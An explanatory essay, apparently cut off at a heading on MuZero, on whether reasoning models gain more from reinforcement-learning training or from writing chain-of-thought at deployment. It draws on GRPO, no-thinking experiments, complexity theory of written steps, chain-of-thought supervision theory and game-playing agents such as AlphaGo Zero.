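# Where the benefit of extended reasoning comes from: training or thinking at deployment

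## What reasoning models are and where their thinking could pay off

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in 2024, and other developers soon followed. These models do far better than their predecessors in mathematics, programming and science, and researchers disagree about why. The improvement could come from the work the model does in its written reasoning each time someone uses it, from lasting changes that training made to the model, or from abilities the model already had but seldom used.

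A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the string and runs the model again. A page of text takes hundreds of these runs. Because each pick is random, the model can answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next.

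The probabilities follow from the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). Pre-training gives the weights their first useful values. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, and adjusts the weights so that it predicts each next token better. The result is a base model, and developers call everything they do to it afterwards post-training. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and are the same for every user. A model in use, with no outside tools, can therefore draw on its weights and on the text in front of it, including whatever it has just written.

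A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. The practice is older than reasoning models. By 2022, researchers had found that a prompt as short as "Let's think step by step" could raise scores on complex tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares two systems' replies to a riddle about a thing that looks dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. One system answers "a sugar cube" at once and then interprets each line to fit that answer. The other goes through the lines first, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean. Both replies are long, but the first system's explanation comes after its answer and so can't change it.

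Reasoning models write most of their chain of thought in a separate block before the visible response. Special markers open and close the block, and the text inside it is the model's thinking.

### Training on checked answers

The usual way to train such a model is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which Lambert and colleagues (2024) named in *Tulu 3*. Until then, developers had mostly scored responses with a second model trained to imitate human preferences. Lambert and colleagues replaced that model with a program that checked each response and gave a fixed reward if it was correct and nothing otherwise. This works wherever a program can check the answer, as with a maths problem that has a known result or code that has to pass tests. Their gains were modest, with their smaller model going from 84.3% to 87.6% on a set of grade-school maths problems.

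To turn rewards into changes in the weights, most projects now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, or one of the many variants that *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) surveys. One training step on one problem shows how GRPO works.

Take the question of how many positive divisors 360 has. The answer is 24. The model, with its present weights, writes sixteen responses, each with its own thinking and its own final number. A program compares each final number with 24 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose that four responses are right. The average reward in the group is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. GRPO scores each response against the group:

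$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains as how much better an action is than the average one in the same situation. Each of the four right responses gets an advantage of +1.73, and each of the twelve wrong ones gets −0.58. Training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the right responses more probable in the contexts where they appeared, and the tokens of the wrong responses less probable. To keep the update small, a clip removes the incentive to move a probability beyond a set proportion of its old value, and a penalty term keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs another network of similar size to estimate the expected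 reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need that network.

Training doesn't grade the reasoning itself. In the simplest version, described above, every token of a response gets the same advantage, so a mistake that the model later corrected gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem, and a sound step in a failed attempt is penalized as much as the error. Habits that tend to lead to right answers become relatively more common only over many problems.

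The formula also shows why thinking might matter for training. If all sixteen responses are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Suppose a model without thinking would solve some problem once in a thousand tries. A group of sixteen responses would then contain a correct one less than 2% of the time. If thinking raises the rate to one in four, 99% of groups will contain one. In this case, thinking produces the correct responses that the model can learn from, regardless of how much it later helps users.

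Guo and colleagues ran this procedure on the base version of DeepSeek-V3, without first showing it worked examples. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 responses per question. The reward depended only on a correct final answer and proper use of the thinking markers. The model's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, its responses also grew steadily longer, and it began to recheck its own steps and try other approaches. Because accuracy and length rose together, we can't tell from the curve alone whether the longer responses caused the improvement or whether the model had become better in a way that would appear even without them.

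### Three accounts of the gain

The philosopher Toby Ord frames the question in terms of cost in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. Reasoning models use additional computing power both in reinforcement learning and each time they answer a question. If the benefit comes from the training, a developer pays for it once and has a smarter model, but if it comes from the long answers, someone pays again at each use. The obvious test is to turn the thinking off, and three accounts of the gain predict different results.

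According to the in-context computation account, a reasoning model does its reasoning in the tokens it writes. It can do only a limited amount of computation per token, but it can write down an intermediate result and build on it. Training teaches it to do this well. If the model can't write out its reasoning, its score should therefore fall back to about where it was before training, especially on problems that need many sequential steps.

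According to the learned behaviour account, the gain is in the weights. Training has given the model better methods, a better sense of which approach suits which problem, and perhaps even answers it can now reach in one go. Most of this should survive when thinking is off. But GRPO, as Guo and colleagues used it, rewarded only responses that included thinking, so the account depends on that training also improving responses without thinking. This may happen because both modes use the same weights, but experiments are needed to show how much.

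On the elicitation account, the ability came from pre-training, and later training mainly makes the model use it. Guo and colleagues lean this way. They conclude that base models hold "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and they note that DeepSeek-V3 had been pre-trained on enough mathematics and code to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to pick out. Whether the gain lasts when thinking is switched off depends on what training brought out. If it was the habit of writing at length, the gain should vanish, but if it was a preference for sound methods over poor ones, much of the gain should stay. The account's distinctive prediction is that the base model should get close to the trained model's results if given a good enough prompt or many attempts at each problem. Researchers measure success over many attempts with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least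 one of k sampled answers is correct.

So the elicitation explanation is compatible with either of the other two, and evidence for it does not settle whether users need the thinking.

### No-thinking mode and the direct answer

"Without thinking" has two meanings in this literature, and many disputes come from confusing them. It can refer to no-thinking mode, in which the thinking block is empty or absent and the model goes straight to its visible response. It can also refer to a direct answer, which has no written steps before it in either the thinking block or the visible response.

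Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, produced no-thinking mode by filling in the thinking block with a single sentence saying that the thinking was finished, then letting the model continue. Their main model had learned to reason by distillation, meaning it was trained on the outputs of another model, DeepSeek-R1. After the dummy block, it still wrote a step-by-step solution followed by an answer. It used two to five times fewer tokens than with thinking on, which leaves plenty of room for reasoning. *AdaptThink* (2025) simplifies the method by forcing the model to close the block with its first token. In hybrid models such as Alibaba's Qwen3 series, which are built to run with or without thinking, the software inserts an empty block whenever the user turns thinking off.

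Asking a model not to reason is less reliable. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), reasoning models often keep reasoning after being explicitly told to skip to the final answer. Even after an empty thinking block, a model may still write out its reasoning in the response. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three Qwen3 models on AIME problems. With thinking on, responses averaged 16,000 to 18,000 tokens. With thinking off, the largest model still wrote about 2,700 tokens, which is several pages of working.

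Researchers who want direct answers have to prevent all this. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff used special prompts and output-format constraints on 43 sets of test questions so that no reasoning token could come before the answer. They estimate that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, succeeds half the time under these conditions on questions that take a person about three minutes. They treat this figure as a lower bound because forcing short answers on a model trained to write long ones may understate what it can do.

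Suppose a trained model keeps most of its score in no-thinking mode. This fits the learned behaviour account, on which the gain is in the weights. It also fits the in-context account, because the model may have reasoned in the visible response, in fewer words. A high score on direct answers, with no written steps, would be much harder to explain on the in-context account. A low score would rule out the strongest form of the learned behaviour account, on which the model no longer needs written steps at all, but training might still have taught it to do more with a few of them.

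### Splitting a gain that has two causes

The cleanest comparison measures all four combinations of training and thinking, with each either present or absent. The scores in this table are invented percentages of problems solved. "Thinking off" means no-thinking mode. For the untrained model, "thinking on" means a prompt to reason at length before answering.

| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
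| Before reasoning training | 30 | 40 |
| After reasoning training | 50 | 80 |

The gain from the worst cell to the best is 50 points. Training alone adds 20 points (from 30 to 50) and thinking alone adds 10 (from 30 to 40). If these gains simply added up, the trained model with thinking on would score 60 instead of 80. The other 20 points are the interaction term, 80 − 50 − 40 + 30, and they appear only when training and thinking are combined. They may arise because only the trained model with thinking on can check its work at length. The untrained model may have room to write but use it aimlessly, while the trained model with thinking off may have learned to check its work but have little room to do so.

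Those 20 points belong to neither cause alone, but any two-way split has to assign them. Adding training first credits it with 20 points and thinking with the remaining 30, while adding thinking first credits it with 10 and training with 40. The same four numbers can therefore support the claim that thinking provides most of the gain or that training provides four-fifths of it. Averaging the two orders gives training 30 and thinking 20, but this is a convention for dividing credit and isn't evidence about causes.

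Published comparisons often lack one cell of the table, and the gap determines the order in which the effects of training and thinking are subtracted. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running the newer model both with and without thinking. It assumes that the newer model is the older one plus reasoning training. It has no figure for the older model thinking at length, so the effect of training is subtracted first and any interaction between the two is credited to thinking. Epoch AI still found a roughly even split. Ord disputes this because the newer model wrote two to three times as much as the older one even with its thinking off. He instead compares the models at equal output length, which treats thinking as a matter of degree and is closer to the truth than the table's on/off division.

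Whether training makes thinking more valuable can also depend on whether the gain is measured in points or as a ratio. Epidemiologists face the same problem when two exposures raise the risk of a disease, and their reporting guideline, *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, distinguishes interaction on an additive scale from interaction on a multiplicative one. In the table above, the interaction is positive on both scales, with thinking multiplying the untrained score by 1.33 and the trained score by 1.6. If the trained model had instead scored 60 without thinking and 75 with it, thinking would have added more points after training than before (15 against 10) but multiplied the score by less (1.25 against 1.33).

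The thesis under test is that thinking can improve a model more through what it teaches during training than through what it adds at deployment. The table shows the deployment benefit, since switching thinking on raises the trained model's score by 30 points. It does not show the training benefit, because the rise from 30 to 50 combines the effect of thinking with that of everything else in the training, such as the practice problems and the rewards. Isolating the effect of thinking requires a fifth number, the score of a model trained on the same problems with thinking off throughout and tested with thinking off. Suppose that score is 35. Thinking during training would then have added 15 points that remain when thinking is switched off, half of what it adds at deployment, and the thesis would fail in this invented case. The thesis would hold if the model trained with thinking had instead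 scored 70 with thinking off and 80 with it on, because the lasting benefit would then be 35 points and the deployment benefit only 10.

This way of counting leaves out the skill of thinking well, which a model learns in training but can use only when it thinks. Counting that skill as a benefit of training would make the thesis much easier to satisfy, but a developer who believed the thesis and turned thinking off would still lose the points that the skill adds.

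The fifth number is also hard to obtain. When Zhu and colleagues kept the thinking block empty throughout training for the largest of their Qwen3 models, its visible responses grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200. They also contained far more phrases like "wait" and "let me check", which normally appear in the thinking block.

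## What theory says written steps can compute and what training can absorb

A reasoning model may be able to do some of its work only by writing it out. How much depends on the network's design. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Some small models have 32 layers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80. At each token, a layer combines the numbers that the layer below produced for that token and all earlier ones, then passes the result up. The top layer's output gives the probabilities for the next token.

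A layer works on all the tokens of a question at once, so a transformer can do a huge amount of work in parallel. It is much worse at calculations in which each step needs the result of the step before. Each layer can advance such a calculation by only a small, fixed amount, and a longer question doesn't add layers. The lower layers also can't use what the upper layers have just computed, because information only moves up. Writing gets around these limits because the software feeds each sampled token back in at the bottom, where the whole stack can build on it. An 80-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can run a chain of dependent steps through as many as 80,000 layers.

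Reinforcement learning doesn't change the limit on what a model can compute between tokens. In an ordinary transformer, training can only make better use of the existing layers. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define the limit as the longest computation a model can do without an intermediate step that people can read. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from Redwood Research, proposes a version of the measure that ordinary reinforcement learning and distillation leave unchanged. It mostly follows the number of layers, and it has grown slowly in openly released models. A different architecture can raise it much faster. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 21,235 for Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B, in units much finer than layers. For DiffusionGemma, a related model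 that refines a block of text over repeated passes, the bound is 608,016 if people can't interpret the intermediate states.

### Tasks that need steps in sequence

Whether the limit matters depends on the task. A machine can add a thousand numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. Complexity theorists classify problems by whether such shortcuts exist. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve for inputs of any length, if the circuits' width can grow polynomially with input length and their gates can take majority votes. Earlier work had shown that transformers without written steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes what written steps add.

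| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L, the class that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | At least every task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one reading of the input |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the class that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

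These gains depend on unproven conjectures. Theorists widely believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class whose circuits may deepen with the logarithm of the input length, but nobody has proved it. *Let Me Think!* (2025) relies on a similar conjecture, that TC⁰ doesn't contain all of L, to argue that a transformer without a chain of thought can't tell whether two points in an arbitrary network are connected. The results in the lower two rows of the table also assume a somewhat idealised transformer. For example, its attention, the mechanism that combines information across tokens, spreads evenly over the highest-scoring tokens and ignores the rest.

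Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, studied transformers that round every number to a fixed precision, as real hardware does. Without written steps, these transformers can solve only problems in an even smaller class, AC⁰, whose circuits have no majority gates. With T written steps, they can evaluate any circuit of T gates, because each token can record the value of one gate. This result allows different weights for each input length, whereas in practice a model uses the same weights for all lengths.

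In these proofs, a step in the visible response extends the computation as much as a step in a thinking block. The limits for zero written steps therefore apply to direct answers but not to no-thinking mode, where a model can still write steps in its response.

### Composing permutations of five objects

The task is to find the final order of five objects in a row, numbered 1 to 5, after a list of instructions to rearrange them. For example, the instruction 21345 swaps the objects in the first and second places and leaves the others where they are.

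Given the list of instructions 21345, 13452, 54321, 23145, someone who writes down the order after each instruction gets 21345, 23451, 15432 and 54132. Each order depends only on the previous order and the next instruction. There are only 120 possible orders, so each step is easy, and a list of n instructions takes n steps.

A machine that can't write can still save time by working in parallel. It merges the first two instructions into the single instruction 23451 and the last two into 43521, then merges those to get 54132. This takes two rounds instead of four, and a list of 1,000 instructions takes ten. But the number of rounds grows with the list, so a long enough list needs more rounds than a fixed number of layers can perform. Another method works at fixed depth for lists of any length when there are four objects or fewer, but probably no such method exists for five. David Barrington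 proved in 1986 that every problem in NC¹ can be turned into a problem about composing permutations of five objects, so a fixed-depth transformer that solved all such composition problems would show that TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task. The models could solve it with written steps, but without them accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than picking a number from 1 to 5 at random. The same happened when the models had to evaluate circuits gate by gate, and the gap was widest in models with few layers.

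Real lists are finite, though, and *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) calculates how long a list a fixed number of layers can handle. That length grows exponentially with depth. If each instruction is a single token, a transformer with 32 layers can handle 107 instructions, and one with 80 layers can handle about 440,000. For deciding whether two points in a network are connected, the limits are 128 points with 32 layers and 2.1 billion with 80. These figures show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. In the paper's experiments, however, the depth that transformers needed to learn such tasks closely matched the theory. So although these tasks are impossible without written steps when inputs can be arbitrarily long, a large model has considerable room to do them on inputs of limited length.

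### The answer as a sum over reasoning texts

Let x be a question, z a reasoning text and y the answer. A model that thinks first can reach the same answer through many different texts, and the total probability of the answer is

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,z)$$

Each term is the probability of writing a particular text times the probability of giving answer y after it. For the earlier question about the divisors of 360, suppose the model factorises 360 into 2³ × 3² × 5 on 70% of tries and correctly answers 24 in 95% of those. On the other 30%, it lists the divisors one by one and gets 24 in 60% of them. The probability of a correct answer is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 84.5%.

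Now train a second model to answer directly, with probabilities Q(y|x). To make its training data, run the thinking model many times, keep the answers and throw away the reasoning. The second model's average loss on a question is

$$-\sum_{y}P(y\mid x)\,\log Q(y\mid x)$$

which is lowest when Q(y|x) equals P(y|x). Training therefore pushes the second model towards the whole sum, although it never sees or writes any z. If it matches the sum on new questions too, it has internalised the reasoning. If it matches only on questions from its training data, it may just have memorised the answers.

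Internalisation in this sense concerns the answers, which the model may reach by a different route. The direct model can even do better than the thinking model it learned from. The thinking model follows one reasoning text per try and gets the divisor question wrong 15.5% of the time. A direct model that matched the sum over all reasoning texts and always gave its most probable answer would be right every time, because it would in effect take a majority vote over those texts.

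A fixed-depth circuit can match the sum if the reasoning is short. Li and colleagues note that it can try every possible text in parallel and keep the branch the model would have written. With two possible values per token, ten tokens give 1,024 branches, while a thousand give about 10^301. So a chain of thought whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete reasoning problem where it would help.

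For long reasoning, the model needs a shortcut. The sum can be hard to compute even when it has few non-zero terms. A perfect solver of the permutation task writes the same text every time, so its sum has only one non-zero term, but finding that text requires many steps in sequence.

### What the reward trains

With θ for the weights and R(y) for the reward of 1 or 0, the quantity that RLVR maximises on a question is

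$$J(\theta)=\sum_{z}\sum_{y}P_\theta(z\mid x)\,P_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,R(y)$$

This is the same sum as before, added up over the correct responses. RLVR thus improves the target that a direct answer would have to match, without training the direct answer itself. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, makes this explicit. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so

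$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{z,y}\Big[R(y)\,\big(\nabla\log P_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla\log P_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

where the average runs over sampled pairs of thinking and response. GRPO uses the advantage A in place of R(y). The term with P(z|x) changes how the model thinks, and the term with P(y|x,z) changes how it responds after that thinking. In no-thinking mode, the model instead uses P(y|x,∅), where ∅ stands for an empty thinking block, and no such term appears. GRPO's clip and penalty don't add one, since they apply to the same sampled tokens. The exception is a model that sometimes leaves the block empty of its own accord during training, because ∅ is then one of the sampled values of z.

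No-thinking mode can still improve through the shared weights. For a small update of size η from one sampled pair, the log-probability of a correct response y* in no-thinking mode changes by about

$$\eta\,A\;\nabla\log P_\theta(y^*\mid x,\varnothing)\cdot\nabla\log P_\theta(z,y\mid x)$$

The mathematics allows the product to be positive or negative. It is positive if the change that makes the successful thinking more likely also makes the correct response more likely without that thinking. This is plausible when the thinking contains a step, such as factorising 360, that would also be a good start to a visible solution. The product can be negative because, after long thinking, the response may only have to copy the final number. Rewarding that could make the model more inclined to state a number without any working, which would make its answers worse when the thinking block is empty.

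A developer can also add a separate distillation step, placing responses the model reached by thinking after an empty thinking block and training the model on them. The update then directly contains P(y|x,∅), the probability of response y to prompt x when the thinking block is empty.

### How worked steps reduce the number of examples

Training on worked steps can help a learner even if it will only ever be asked for answers. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, compared learners that see only questions and answers with learners that also see the correct steps, and judged both by their answers alone. The learner starts with a set of candidate rules and rejects any that disagree with an example. Suppose a bad candidate gives the wrong answer to 1% of questions but has an error in its steps or answer on 50% of questions. An example with steps has a 50% chance of exposing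 it, compared with 1% for an example with only the answer.

Altabaa and colleagues turn this into a general measure. For the correct rule h* and another candidate h, they define

$$I(h_*,h)=-\log\Pr_x\big[h\text{ and }h_*\text{ agree on both steps and answer}\big]$$

The CoT information I(ε) is the lowest value of this among all candidates that answer more than a fraction ε of questions wrongly. The probability that such a candidate survives m examples is at most $e^{-mI(\varepsilon)}$. If there are |H| candidates, it follows that

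$$m=\frac{\log|H|+\log(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

examples are enough to bring the error down to ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With answers only, the denominator is ε. The bad candidate above has a value of −log 0.5, or about 0.69, so if no other candidate is harder to expose, the steps cut the number of examples by a factor of about 70.

In simulations, the formula predicted the savings well. When the learner had to identify a small state machine from ten-symbol inputs, the theory predicted a 600-fold saving, and the actual saving was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. For a rule that repeatedly computes a new symbol from the last eight, the theory predicted a 6-fold saving and the learner achieved about 5-fold. In this theory, correct steps never hurt as long as one candidate reproduces both the steps and the answers. If no candidate can reproduce the steps, training on them can hurt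 a learner that would have done well on answers alone.

The theory applies most directly to distillation, where a teacher supplies the steps, and less directly to RLVR, where the model has to find them itself. It also covers how many examples training needs, but not whether a network could carry out the learned rule in a single pass. Li and colleagues tested whether models could do well with information about the steps but no extra room for computation. They trained some transformers to predict the correct running result at each position of the input, without letting them write anything down. On addition modulo 7, such models could do well at moderate lengths with few layers. On the permutation task, only the models that wrote their steps did well.

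Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, studied what a model learns from worked steps that stop early. Their teacher fits a linear formula to data by gradient descent, correcting its estimate a little at each step. The model learns to predict each estimate from the one before. At test time it works from its own estimates, for more steps than it saw in training. They proved that a simplified one-layer model, given enough short demonstrations, learns the exact update rule and can continue correctly past the point where the teacher stopped.

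Whether the model learns the rule depends on the total number of steps shown in training, relative to the size of the problem. Let M be the number of training problems, K the number of steps shown for each, and D the number of unknowns in each problem. The model has D² parameters to learn. Every step after the first supplies D constraints. The first step starts from an estimate of zero, so it gives no information about how to use an earlier estimate. If each problem comes with more data points than unknowns, the model learns the rule when M(K − 1) exceeds D. With 96 unknowns, 97 problems with two steps each would be enough, as would 25 problems with five steps each.

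With fewer data points than unknowns, the model needs more demonstrations, and adding some can make it worse at first. Its squared error, which had grown with the square of the number of steps, starts to grow exponentially, because the model learns to build on its previous estimate before it learns to correct it. Adding still more demonstrations fixes this. Takanami and Pehlevan also saw performance worsen and then recover in small attention models in which they trained all the weights. In this setting, the demonstrations teach the model to think well, since it still has to take the steps one at a time at deployment.

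### When reinforcement learning produces thinking

RLVR rewards only the result, so it isn't obvious why it should produce thinking. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) study this using the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent in some state takes an action, may receive a reward and moves to a new state. Their "thought MDP" adds thought actions, which earn no reward and change only a thought state inside the agent. Each step, whether a thought or an outward action, multiplies the value of later rewards by a discount factor γ below 1.

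The best possible policy in a thought MDP never thinks. If an agent thinks k times and then acts, the delay reduces its expected reward by a factor of γᵏ, so it would do better to take the same action at once. But thinking can still be useful during learning. Let v(s,τ) be the expected reward from state s with thought state τ. Policy improvement replaces an outward action with a thought that leads to τ′ only if

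$$\gamma\,v(s,\tau')>v(s,\tau)$$

The agent must therefore already behave better in the new thought state than in the old one. Thinking brings out an ability the agent already has, as the elicitation account would predict. Hanna and Corrado compare this to the search some game-playing programs do before a move.

They illustrate it with a corridor of ten positions and a goal at one end. At first, the agent always walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, it switches its thought state and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it skips the thought when it is close to the goal, and after ten it no longer thinks. Thinking helped the agent learn and then became unnecessary, so the corridor is a small example of the learned behaviour account.

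There are two reasons to doubt that language models would also stop thinking. First, the proof assumes that the agent can learn any action for any state. If a state is a long enough list of permutations, a fixed-depth transformer probably can't produce the right answer immediately, so the best policy it can learn may have to include thinking. Second, the proof requires thinking to lower the agent's return, but Guo and colleagues' reward did not depend on length. Without a discount or a length penalty, an agent that thinks and then answers correctly gets the same return as one that answers correctly immediately, so it has no incentive to stop thinking.

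To see whether language models meet the condition for thinking to emerge, Hanna and Corrado asked 11 of them to add five four-digit numbers. No model was right more than 7.2% of the time. When Hanna and Corrado added the correct running totals to the prompt, accuracy rose to between 28.5% and 96.1%. The test shows that correct intermediate steps help, but not how often the models would produce them on their own.

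Their other experiment used a five-by-five grid. An agent could move in four directions or output A, B or C, which had no effect on the grid. In pre-training, it imitated another agent that headed for the lower right corner after outputting A and the upper left corner after outputting B, and switched between the two at random. Hanna and Corrado then used reinforcement learning to train it on a new task, which was to visit the lower right corner and then the upper left, and rewarded it only for completing both. They compared four agents, one for each combination of having or lacking pre-training and having or lacking the ability to output letters.

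The pre-trained agent that could output letters learned much faster than the others. It learned to output A, go to the lower right, output B and go to the upper left. The pre-trained agent without letters began to learn too, but took many more rounds. It had found that moving down a few times could trigger the same habit as the letter A. Neither of the agents without pre-training learned the task. This supports the idea that thinking makes rewards easier to find when the agent already has useful skills.

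The agent never stopped thinking, however. Letters made up about 30% of its actions at first and settled at around 15%, or about two per 14-step episode, one for each corner. None of the four agents was trained with letters and then tested without them, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the skill would have remained.

### Which tasks a model could internalise

Training could in principle move some reasoning entirely into the weights, for inputs of any length. This includes reasoning short enough for the model to try all the possibilities in parallel, and tasks such as addition modulo 7 that fixed-depth circuits can do. Tasks like composing permutations or checking whether points in a graph are connected can move into the weights only up to a certain size, though in an 80-layer model that limit may be higher than any practical use requires.

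The problems most likely to require written steps are the hardest ones in P, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit gate by gate. Theorists believe these have no general parallel shortcut, even one whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. If the chain of dependent gates is much longer than the model's layers can follow, no amount of training should let the model answer correctly every time without written steps. It might still guess well on typical cases or memorise particular ones.

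It can be hard to tell which kind of task one has. Li and colleagues also trained transformers to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime. Starting from 3 and dividing by 7, ten squarings give 4. There is a shortcut, even though the task looks sequential. Ten squarings raise 3 to the power 1,024, and because 7 is prime, only the remainder of 1,024 after division by 6 matters. That remainder is 4, and 3⁴ = 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 7. The shortcut needs far fewer steps when the number of squarings is large. The transformers still had difficulty learning the task without written steps, so a model may not learn a shortcut even when one exists.

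No one has placed competition mathematics in any of these classes. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens trying and checking approaches before it reaches a one-page solution. It may still have to write out that solution, because the steps depend on one another. The search is a better candidate for training to absorb, since a model that had learned to pick the right approach straight away would need to write only the solution.

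## Game-playing agents that plan in training and act without planning

The same question arises in an older and simpler form with game-playing programs. Before it moves, such a program can search, which means playing out possible continuations and comparing where they lead. Search uses computing power at every move, just as thinking does at every answer. A developer can turn search on or off separately in training and in play to measure how much of its benefit ends up in the weights.

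### Expert iteration

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) presents a training method called expert iteration. The apprentice is a neural network that picks a move in one pass, without searching, and the expert is a slower search. The apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert searches from each of them, and a new apprentice learns to imitate the expert's choices. The new apprentice then guides the expert's search, which makes the expert stronger, and the cycle repeats.

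AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced in 2017, learned in the same way. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a network that takes the board as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. In training, a Monte Carlo tree search then runs 1,600 simulations from that board. Each simulation favours moves that have scored well so far, with a bonus for moves that the network rates as probable and the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win from there, and the search averages that estimate into the score of every move that led there. The more often the search visits a move, the more likely the program is to play it.

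Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search finds a strong reply to the first move, so it makes 320 visits to that move, 1,200 to the second and 80 to the third. Training then pushes the network towards probabilities of 20%, 75% and 5% by reducing

$$-\sum_{a}\pi(a)\,\log p(a)$$

where π(a) is the search's probability for move a and p(a) is the network's. This has the same form as the loss for training a model to answer directly from a thinking model's answers. On a similar board, the network will now propose the second move itself, and the search can spend its simulations looking further ahead. Training also moves the network's estimate of the winner towards the actual result of each game.

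Anthony and colleagues tested their version on Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Their first expert was a plain search with 10,000 simulations per move and no network. After enough imitation, the network won 87 of 162 games against this expert without searching. When they used the network to guide the search, the combination won 97% of games against the plain search. The network made the search twice as slow, but doubling the plain search's simulations to use the same amount of time gave a win rate of only 56%. Later in training, apprentice networks comfortably beat earlier experts.

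### What search still adds in Go and chess

Silver and colleagues trained their largest AlphaGo Zero network for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. They then rated it with and without search, alongside earlier versions of AlphaGo. On the Elo scale they used, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Search during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 5,185 |
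| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network only | No | 3,055 |

The network had started from random play. By the end, it was within 90 points of AlphaGo Fan, the version that had beaten the European champion, although AlphaGo Fan searched for five seconds per move on 176 graphics processors. But search still added 2,130 points. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. We can't tell from the ratings how much of the network's strength came from imitating search, because they include no network of the same design trained without it.

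Chess programs also lose strength without search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) rated AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, at 2,470 with 400 simulations per move and 1,777 when it played the network's preferred move. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same type, fell from 2,858 to 2,292.

A larger network with more training data might close the gap, so Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers on 15.3 billion move evaluations by the chess engine Stockfish. The transformers reached Elo ratings of 2,025 with 9 million weights, 2,259 with 136 million and 2,299 with 270 million. Stockfish scored 2,711 under the time limit used to produce the evaluations. The largest transformer played at grandmaster level in fast online games against people, but Ruoss and colleagues concluded that perfect distillation of the search was "still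 beyond reach". The transformers also evaluated each legal move separately, so choosing a move took about 30 runs of the network.

### MuZero on eight tasks

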